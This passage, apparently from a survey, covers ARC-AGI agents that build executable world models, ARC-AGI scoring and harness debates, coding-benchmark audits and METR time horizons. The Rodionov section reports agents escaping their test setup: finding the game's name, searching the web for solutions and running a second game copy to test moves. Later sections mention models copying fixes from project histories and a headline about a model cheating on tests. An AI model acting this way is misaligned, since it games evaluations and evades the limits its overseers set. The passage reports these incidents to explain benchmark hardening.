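STEPS = {"right": (1, 0), "left": (-1, 0), "up": (0, 1), "down": (0, -1)}

def predict(state, action):
    x, y = state
    dx, dy = STEPS[action]
    return (x + dx, y + dy)
```

It presses "right" again. The model predicts (3, 1), but the square stays at (2, 1). The grey cell seems to have blocked it, so the agent replaces the last line, using GREY for the set of grey cells:

```python
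    new = (x + dx, y + dy)
    return state if new in GREY else new
```

The new version reproduces both recorded moves, so the agent uses it to look for a route. The yellow cell is one column to the right and two rows up, so there are three shortest routes, each three moves long. The agent simulates all three without making a real move. It rules out "right, up, up" and "up, up, right", which both run into a grey cell, and finds that "up, right, up" reaches the yellow one.

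The plan still depends on guesses. The agent has never pressed "up", touched the second grey cell or seen what the yellow cell does. The model also wrongly allows the square to leave the grid, but that doesn't affect this plan.

This is the same cycle as counterexample-guided synthesis, except that the counterexamples come from the environment. An SMT solver can check a program on every input, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so a model that fits every past observation may still mispredict the result of the next action.

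### WorldCoder and Code World Models

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, described an agent that builds a Python model of its environment by interacting with it. The model must explain what the agent has seen and must also be optimistic, meaning that it allows some plan that leads to a reward. In the grid example, a model in which no route reached the yellow cell would fail this test even if it fitted both moves, so the agent would keep looking for another model.

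On small grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed fewer interactions with the environment than deep reinforcement learning, and less computation than agents that call a language model at every step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the lower computation to WorldCoder using its language model to build a simulation that runs without further calls to the model, while other agents use the model itself to simulate the world.

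*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), by Nicola Dainese and colleagues, followed three months later. In their system, a language model edits a Python class that represents the environment, and a tree search chooses which versions to develop further. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the search favours versions that best fit previously recorded transitions, so the system doesn't have to explore. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes later work, also named Code World Models, that turns a game's written rules into a simulator.

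The games of ARC-AGI-3 have no written rules or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, which may not show the full state. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a scrolling view in which two identical pictures come from different parts of the map, so the same move leads to different results. A model that uses only the current picture can't predict both results.

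### Rodionov's system for ARC-AGI-3

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a workspace with three nearly empty files to fill in:

| File | What its code does |
|---|---|
| State | Works out the state from the observed grid, and draws the grid for a given state |
| Transitions | Calculates how each action changes the state |
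| Planner | Searches for a series of actions that completes the level |

The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It updates the files to account for what it has observed.
2. It runs a verifier, which replays past actions through the model and compares the predicted grids with the recorded ones. Another verifier checks that the planner can still find a winning plan, inside the model, for each level already solved.
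3. It passes a plan to an executor, which carries out each action in both the model and the real game. If the two grids differ after any step, the executor stops and saves the mismatch for the agent to study.
4. When prompted, it simplifies the model by replacing special cases with shared rules.

The last step takes the place of a formal minimum description length objective. A simple control script prompts the agent to simplify before it continues, when it seems stuck and after it loses a level, but nobody measures the program's length. An agent that had written "cell (3, 1) is blocked" and later "cell (2, 3) is blocked" might merge them into "grey cells block movement", which could also work on the next level.

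The agent has direct access to the game, so it can bypass the executor. The prompt instructs it to use the executor and to treat every mismatch as an error it must fix, but does not enforce this.

#### Results and discarded runs

Rodionov ran the system once on each of the 25 public games, starting each time with an empty workspace. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 games and had a mean efficiency score of 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight games and scored 41.29%. The score is higher when the system completes levels in few actions compared with people playing for the first time.

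Results for individual games varied widely. The weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100% on one game where GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%, and 36.84% on another where GPT-5.5 scored 0% after 1,586 actions. With one run per game, these differences could easily be chance. Seven of the ten games that GPT-5.5 failed to complete ended early because of an outage or a usage limit. Rodionov kept those partial scores because difficult runs take longer and are more likely to be interrupted. Restarting them would have removed some of the worst results.

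He suspects that the agent often commits too early to a wrong model and then keeps refining it. A verifier can't prevent this if the wrong model fits everything seen so far. He suggests having the agent choose actions that could prove its model wrong, or build several models in parallel.

Rodionov also discarded his earlier results because agents had been able to get information from outside the game. An agent could find the game's real name, for example in the list of running programs, and search the web for solutions. It could also start a second copy of the game and try out moves there without affecting its score. One run appeared to have downloaded a scorecard or related material, and another appeared to have started a second copy. The later harness hides the name, blocks general internet access and prevents agents from starting a second copy. Rodionov had no access to the private games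 and did most of the development on one public game, so the scores may not carry over to new games.

### OPINE-World: finding objects and choosing experiments

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, July 2026) extended WorldCoder to environments where nobody has defined the objects. The system writes code that turns the coloured cells into a list of objects with types, positions and other properties. It keeps a Python simulator of how they behave, along with notes in plain English for ideas that are still too uncertain to program.

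It also counts what happens to each type of object after each action in each kind of situation. From these counts, it estimates the probability of an outcome as

(1 + number of times this outcome occurred) / (number of possible outcomes + number of trials)

Suppose "right" has moved the blue square three times and left it in place once. The estimates are 4/6 for moving and 2/6 for staying. The games have no randomness, so a mixed record means the system has grouped together situations that differ in an important way. It looks for a feature that separates them, such as a grey cell blocking the square. If the system has never tried an action, both estimates are 1/2, which also marks the action as worth testing.

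With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.40% on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. Without the counts, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. In two of the games, the agent without counts kept repeating similar moves and never tested the interaction it needed. Random exploration of objects didn't provide enough useful evidence either.

Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organising the simulator's code, using variations of one game. Programs that had to keep separate rules for each type of object made the worst predictions, because one event often changes several objects at once. The most accurate programs stored objects separately but could calculate their interactions together. The method assumes a world without randomness or continuous motion, so it would need major changes to work with, for example, a robot.

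### Does the agent need a simulator?

Rodionov tested this in a follow-up from July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. He compared four versions of a simpler agent, all of which could run Python. The first kept only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a simulator, the third also had to simplify it, and the fourth also had to check it against past observations.

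The fourth version scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at both levels of reasoning effort, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more compute. Requiring a simulator without the other steps did not always help. With GPT-5.5, the agent did better with the written description alone. Using a better model or more reasoning effort often changed the score more than switching versions did. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version with only a description completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than people.

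A more accurate simulator doesn't guarantee better play either. Lehmann and colleagues' system, Tycho, lets the agent decide when to have a helper build or repair a simulator. With Opus 4.8, Tycho scored 88.49 this way, while a version that automatically repaired the simulator after each failed check scored 83.07. The automatic repairs produced much more accurate models of the games, but a simulator can predict every movement without identifying the goal. The researchers ran each version only once per game, so the five-point difference may be partly due to chance.

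The rules also don't have to be executable. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that Astra described game mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. ARC Prize's harness let it carry notes forward but didn't require it to write a simulator. A verifier can't run such notes, so the model has to apply the rules correctly itself. Kamradt's report is observational, so it doesn't show how much the shorthand contributed to Astra's score.

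Other systems leave out the simulator by design. NVIDIA reported a perfect score for AVO, an agent with long-term memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. (NVIDIA's CodeAct agent is a different system.) Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, also reported a perfect score for an agent that looks at pictures of the game and reasons in ordinary language. Both systems, like Tycho in its best run, used Claude Opus 5:

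| System | Executable world model | Score on the public games | Actions for all 183 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Available when the agent wants it | 100.00 | 6,641 |
| AVO | Not part of the design | 100.00 | 6,624 |
| VISTA | Not part of the design | 100.00 | 7,302 |

People playing for the first time needed 17,135 actions. The three systems differ in too many ways for the table to show what a simulator adds, but an agent can reach the top score without being required to build one. All three scores come from the developers and cover only the public games. Opus 5 was released after those games, so it may have seen them in training.

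The *VISTA* experiments suggest that access to past observations greatly improves an agent's performance. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.05 when it kept written notes. When Han and colleagues also let it look back at any earlier picture, its score rose to 94.10.

### Searching a log, and the claim about tokens

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with text. Their harness saves every action and the resulting grid in a log, which can grow to more than 300,000 lines. The agent searches the log with ordinary commands and Python scripts. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised the average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. An agent that could read the log but not search it or run code scored only 23.1%, so the log was useful mainly because the agent could analyse it with programs.

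Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar agent using Opus 5. The post repeats a claim from the PRO-LONG research that this kind of memory uses 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than specialised harnesses with similar scores. Fox and colleagues based the claim on two comparisons with systems that have the agent write a simulator, Rodionov's first system and one named Schema:

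| Comparison, up to 500 actions per game | Score with the log | Score with the simulator | Reduction in billed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's first system, average score | 41.2% | 45.1% | 5.8 times |
| Schema, better of two runs | 82.1% | 84.4% | 4.2 times |

Rodionov's score is lower here than his own 58.12%, presumably because the limit cut off his longer runs. The log-based agent's saving came with slightly lower scores in both comparisons. "Billed tokens" measure cost rather than the amount of text, so a token that the model writes counts as five or six, and a cached input token counts as a tenth.

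The comparison with Schema is also imperfect because Schema's developers published only the better run of each game. Fox and colleagues therefore counted only the retained runs for both systems. When they counted both of their own runs but still only one of Schema's, the saving fell to a factor of two. Schema's results also combined runs by Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the log-based agent used only Fable 5.

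The log-based agents also sometimes wrote simulators without being told to. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. The agent wrote functions that simulated how the blocks move, added new rules as later levels introduced them, and searched for routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% for the agent without a log. In another game, it wrote a script that replayed every logged action through its simulator and compared the results with the recorded grids, much as Rodionov's verifier does.

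## Measuring abstraction with the ARC-AGI tests

Many of the systems in earlier sections competed on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The tests measure how well a person or an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or a short period of play. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests.

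### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. A chess program may be unbeatable because its programmers built in a lot of chess knowledge, or because it trained on millions of games. In neither case does its strength show that it could learn a different game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. In simplified form, a system's result on one task is

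skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Suppose two people with the same knowledge of card games reach the same standard at a new one, the first after 10 rounds and the second after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but the first needed a hundredth of the experience. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, which no algorithm can calculate in general. The formula is therefore a guide to designing tests and doesn't give a number that anyone can compute.

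The ARC-AGI tests are designed to keep prior knowledge equal. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as what an object is and how to count, which children typically have before the age of four. Experience is much harder to control, because a language model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles, and people outside the company that built it usually can't check.

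### The puzzles, and how well people do on them

One ARC-AGI-1 task uses 4 × 4 grids with some cells left blank. Here is an example pair of that type, with numbers in place of colours:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| – 1 2 3 | 4 1 2 3 |
| – 3 1 – | 2 3 1 4 |
| 3 – 4 1 | 3 2 4 1 |
| – 4 – 2 | 1 4 3 2 |

In one task, the rule is to fill in the blank cells so that every colour occurs once in each row and column. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved this task using 96 tokens of reasoning, while Google's more thorough Deep Think mode used 138,000. Other tasks follow different rules and have larger grids, up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. A task usually gives about three example pairs of grids, and one of the solver's two attempts must get every cell of the new grid right.

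ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or typical time for a person | 30 seconds per task | 5 minutes per task | A few minutes per game, up to about 20 |
| Human result | Two people scored 97% and 98% | At least two people solved every task | At least two people completed every game |

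ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets of tasks, one semi-private and one private, for each of the newer tests. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so it has to send those tasks to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep them, but some tasks could still leak. Very few people have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses for its annual competition.

The human results are not directly comparable. The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 is the score of one person who tried all 100 private tasks. ARC Prize lists people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but it selected tasks that at least two of its testers could solve, so this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls the listing misleading and argues from ARC Prize's technical paper that the comparable figure is about 53%.

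ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. They had no instructions and played each game for the first time. ARC Prize published all 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players completed the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 completed one of the hardest. These figures support ARC Prize's claim that people can solve every game, although most attempts failed.

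### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a grid in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of whether two games are too similar, based on the idea behind minimum description length. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

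The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they used and takes the one in the middle as the baseline h. If the model completes the level in a actions, its level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)<sup>2</sup>)

according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero. A game's score is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

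Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions for every level of a six-level game, and a model gets stuck on level 5:

| Level (and weight) | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.15 (4.00 without the limit) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46 and the weights add up to 21, so the game's score is 6.46/21, or 30.8%. Another rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/21 or 47.6%, so that a model can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast. The total score is the average over all games.

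Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, a model that completes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. A model that plays the first three of six levels at human speed and then stops scores 28.6%, so the total alone doesn't show whether a model was slow or got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published games that the average human tester scored 48%. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so an average player, who often fails, can't match it.

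Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason at length or run tests on an executable world model without lowering its score. In terms of Chollet's formula, the score measures experience within the game but not computing power or anything the system learned in training.

### Writing the rule or predicting the answer

A solver can approach an ARC puzzle by induction, inferring a rule or program from the examples and running it on the new input, or by transduction, predicting the output grid directly. Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues compared the two in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024).

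The researchers started with over a hundred puzzles that people had programmed by hand, and used language models to generate a very large number of variations. They then trained two copies of the same small language model on these puzzles, one to write a Python program for each puzzle and the other to write the output grid.

The two models solved different puzzles, although they had the same design and learned from the same problems. Induction did better on exact calculations and on rules that combine several concepts, while transduction did better on rules that depend on perception and are hard to define precisely. For example, code that counts 17 red cells and draws a line of that length is easy to write, but code that repairs a smudged pattern is much harder.

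Another advantage of a program is that the system can test it on the examples before using it. Li and colleagues therefore used a program if one fitted every example, and the predicted grid otherwise. With further training at test time, the combined system solved 56.75% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, close to the roughly 60% an average person solves.

Later systems used both approaches. SOAR, Berman's first system and Pang's system all search for programs, whereas the winners of the 2024 and 2025 competitions relied on test-time training. Some very small networks also do well at direct prediction. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises a draft answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, a compression-based system with 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking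 about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

Chollet and colleagues describe all of these as refinement loops. In their view, test-time training also improves a program, but one stored in the network's weights.

### From 20% to near-perfect scores

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later, test-time training brought the best competition score to 53.5%. Language models on their own did much worse at first. Chollet put GPT-4o at 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which OpenAI had trained on the public training tasks, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

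ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first. NVARC won the 2025 competition with a score of 24% on the private set, at $0.20 per task. Commercial models, which don't have to meet the competition's limits on computing power, were already ahead. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task.

The company Poetiq did better still with a harness that repeatedly refines Gemini 3 Pro's answers. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but also the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from refinement, because the same money would have paid for about 38 separate attempts per task, which might also have raised the score. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 without such a harness.

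Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. These are ARC Prize's official results on the semi-private games:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort, and the run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. At medium effort it scored 38.6%, and the run cost more, $48,090, because Astra needed more moves when it thought less about each one.

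Tycho, AVO and VISTA got their perfect scores on the 25 public games, so those scores are not comparable with these. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The developer of forge, a competition entry, found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict his score on the hidden ones, according to ARC Prize (2026).

It isn't clear whether the public or hidden games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with ARC Prize's harness. That fits the first description better, but it is only one model's result.

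The 2026 competition has separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize set an entry deadline of 2 November and planned to announce the results on 4 December. Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 track must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, so a winning score well below Astra's would not be surprising.

### The dispute over harnesses

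ARC Prize first tested models on ARC-AGI-3 with a very simple harness. Each model got a short prompt saying that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. It had no tools, not even a way to run code. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies this setup by arguing that a general intelligence should be able to handle a new task without task-specific software. A high score with a specialised harness might show only that the harness's designers understood the games.

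ARC Prize had some evidence for this. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without a harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* also concludes from this that the format of the game's pictures doesn't hold models back, since a model with the right strategy can win with the same format. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do. Success at one game shows only that the model could read that game's grid well enough, so ARC Prize's evidence doesn't settle the question.

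OpenAI objected to the simple harness in July 2026. It had looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol played and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model kept its short notes but had to work out much of the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the earliest moves, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The first keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The second, compaction, replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, the model raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

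The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better. The comparison between 13.3% and 38.3% is much stronger because both scores are from the same model on the same games.

In a reply that The Decoder also reports, Chollet still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable as long as the settings and costs were clear.

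This distinction resolves much of the dispute. ARC Prize's evidence about the specialised harnesses is a good reason to exclude strategies for particular games, but OpenAI's settings contained none. Human testers remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so letting a model keep its reasoning makes its test conditions more like theirs.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for storing reasoning and summarising long conversations. Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models under equal conditions, while its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness is a better estimate of what it can do with the memory OpenAI designed for it. The 37-point gap also means a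 low score on the Standard harness may reflect limits in memory more than limits in reasoning.

### Could models have learned the tests in advance?

Hidden tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers. ARC Prize argues that models can still "overfit on knowledge" by learning so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are no longer really new. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A company has a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, checks the answers, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, the model has seen one similar to almost every hidden puzzle, so it needs to work out little for itself.

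ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning included phrases such as "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, so the model was very probably trained on ARC data.

That doesn't show that the model had trained on millions of imitations, or how much any such training raised its score. The colour code is in many public papers and programs, and ARC Prize publishes training puzzles. ARC Prize says it doesn't know how much this kind of overfitting helps, or whether companies do it on purpose. It also regards the underlying ability as real progress, since models without reasoning couldn't adapt even to elementary new puzzles.

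One answer to the problem is to make the hidden tasks less like the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the hidden games use many mechanics absent from the public ones. That makes it harder to explain Astra's score by training on imitations of the public games. Training could still explain the score, because a company could also train a model on a wide variety of invented games, and ARC Prize cannot inspect the training data. Whether such training is cheating or legitimate learning depends partly on definitions. Under Chollet's formula it counts as experience, so it would lower the model's intelligence for a given level of skill, but the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for it.

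### Correct answers with the wrong rule

Another way to test understanding is to ask the model for its rule. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each based on a basic concept such as "inside and outside". They asked reasoning models, including o3, for both the output grid and the rule that produced it, then judged whether the rule expressed the intended concept.

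When the models received the grids as text, the best ones got about as many answers right as people did, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's rules did. Suppose a puzzle's intended rule is "remove the largest object", and the largest object is also the leftmost one in every example. The rule "remove the leftmost object" then fits the examples too, just as four rules fit "John Smith". A model that infers this rule still gets the right answer if the largest object is also the leftmost one in the test grid, so a score based on answers alone doesn't show which rule the model inferred.

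The models got far fewer answers right when they received pictures, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone may overestimate abstract reasoning with text and underestimate it with images.

The first finding is open to several objections. Models can describe their own reasoning badly, so the rule a model states may not be the one it used. A rule that fits all the examples is also, in a sense, a legitimate solution, and people sometimes give unintended rules too. Finally, the study tested models from 2025, so it doesn't show how often Astra's answers rest on such rules. Still, the difference between people and models needs an explanation, and poor descriptions seem unlikely to account for all of it when the stated rule is a specific shortcut that produces the right answer.

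Asking for a program avoids the doubt about descriptions, because running the program produces the answer. But a program can still follow an unintended rule, as three of Dyachenko's evolved programs did. More varied test grids would catch more of these shortcuts, since a coincidence is less likely to hold in all of them.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 game recordings together with the models' reasoning. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions even though its reasoning relied on a false rule, that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus 4.7 then adopted another wrong rule, that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game, so completing the first level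 by luck earned it very little credit.

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra completed nearly every level of 55 hidden games, which a model could hardly do by relying on coincidences like this one. Its 99.9% score is therefore much better evidence that it found working rules than a correct answer to a single puzzle would be. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. In each game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the goal is fixed, whereas many tasks outside games have neither property.

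## How well current systems write software

Most programming work consists of changing existing software, often hundreds of thousands of lines that other people wrote. The best-known coding benchmarks therefore take their tasks from the history of real projects.

### How a repository benchmark works

A repository is a project's code together with the record of every change to it. Suppose users of a donor management program complained that its spreadsheet export breaks when a name contains a comma. A developer fixed the bug and added two tests for such names. A benchmark can turn this into a task as follows:

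1. The benchmark's designers restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
2. They give the agent the complaint and the old code, but not the fix or the new tests.
3. The agent edits the code.
4. The harness adds the two hidden tests and runs them. They failed on the old code, so a pass shows that the agent changed the right behavior.
5. The harness also runs the project's older tests, in case the agent broke something else.

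The agent solves the task only if all the tests pass. Nobody reads its code, so a clumsy fix scores the same as a good one.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python programming tasks, in August 2024. Companies soon quoted scores on it in most announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the tasks were also in leading models' training data.

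OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI built the benchmark, and its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the tasks broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 of them broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

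The audit found four main faults, which the donor export can illustrate:

| Fault | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test calls a function by the name the developer happened to choose | Rejects correct work |
| Missing requirement | The test expects quotation marks around every name, which the complaint never mentions | Rejects correct work |
| Weak test | The test checks only that the export produces a file | Accepts incomplete work |
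| Misleading request | The complaint asks for semicolons, but the test expects commas | Rejects work that follows the request |

These faults make the 80.3% score hard to interpret. A model with that score solved 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of broken tasks, and only 482 by the higher. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. Weak tests explain only some of these passes, because the engineers listed that fault first in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. For the others, the model may have guessed the expected details from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have known the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied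 solutions from the projects' change records.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full benchmark, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, since a task with a weak test is broken but easy to solve. CAIS runs every model with the same setup, which makes its comparisons fairer, but the broken tasks affect its scores too. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is still too large for the faults to explain, because the tasks had the same faults at the start. Differences of a few points between the best models are now very weak evidence that one is better than another.

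### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in 40 minutes.

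METR has people complete the tasks first, then runs each model several times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 16 hours and k = 1, the curve gives these predictions:

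| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model that completes half of the 16-hour tasks still fails a fair number of much shorter ones. If its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is a quarter of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon would be only about ten minutes. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), citing Ethan Mollick, gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking every result.

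The 50% horizon has grown very fast. These are METR's estimates, most of them as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, rounds them:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

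The last two values are much less certain than the others. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Solving one more of these five raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR therefore considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

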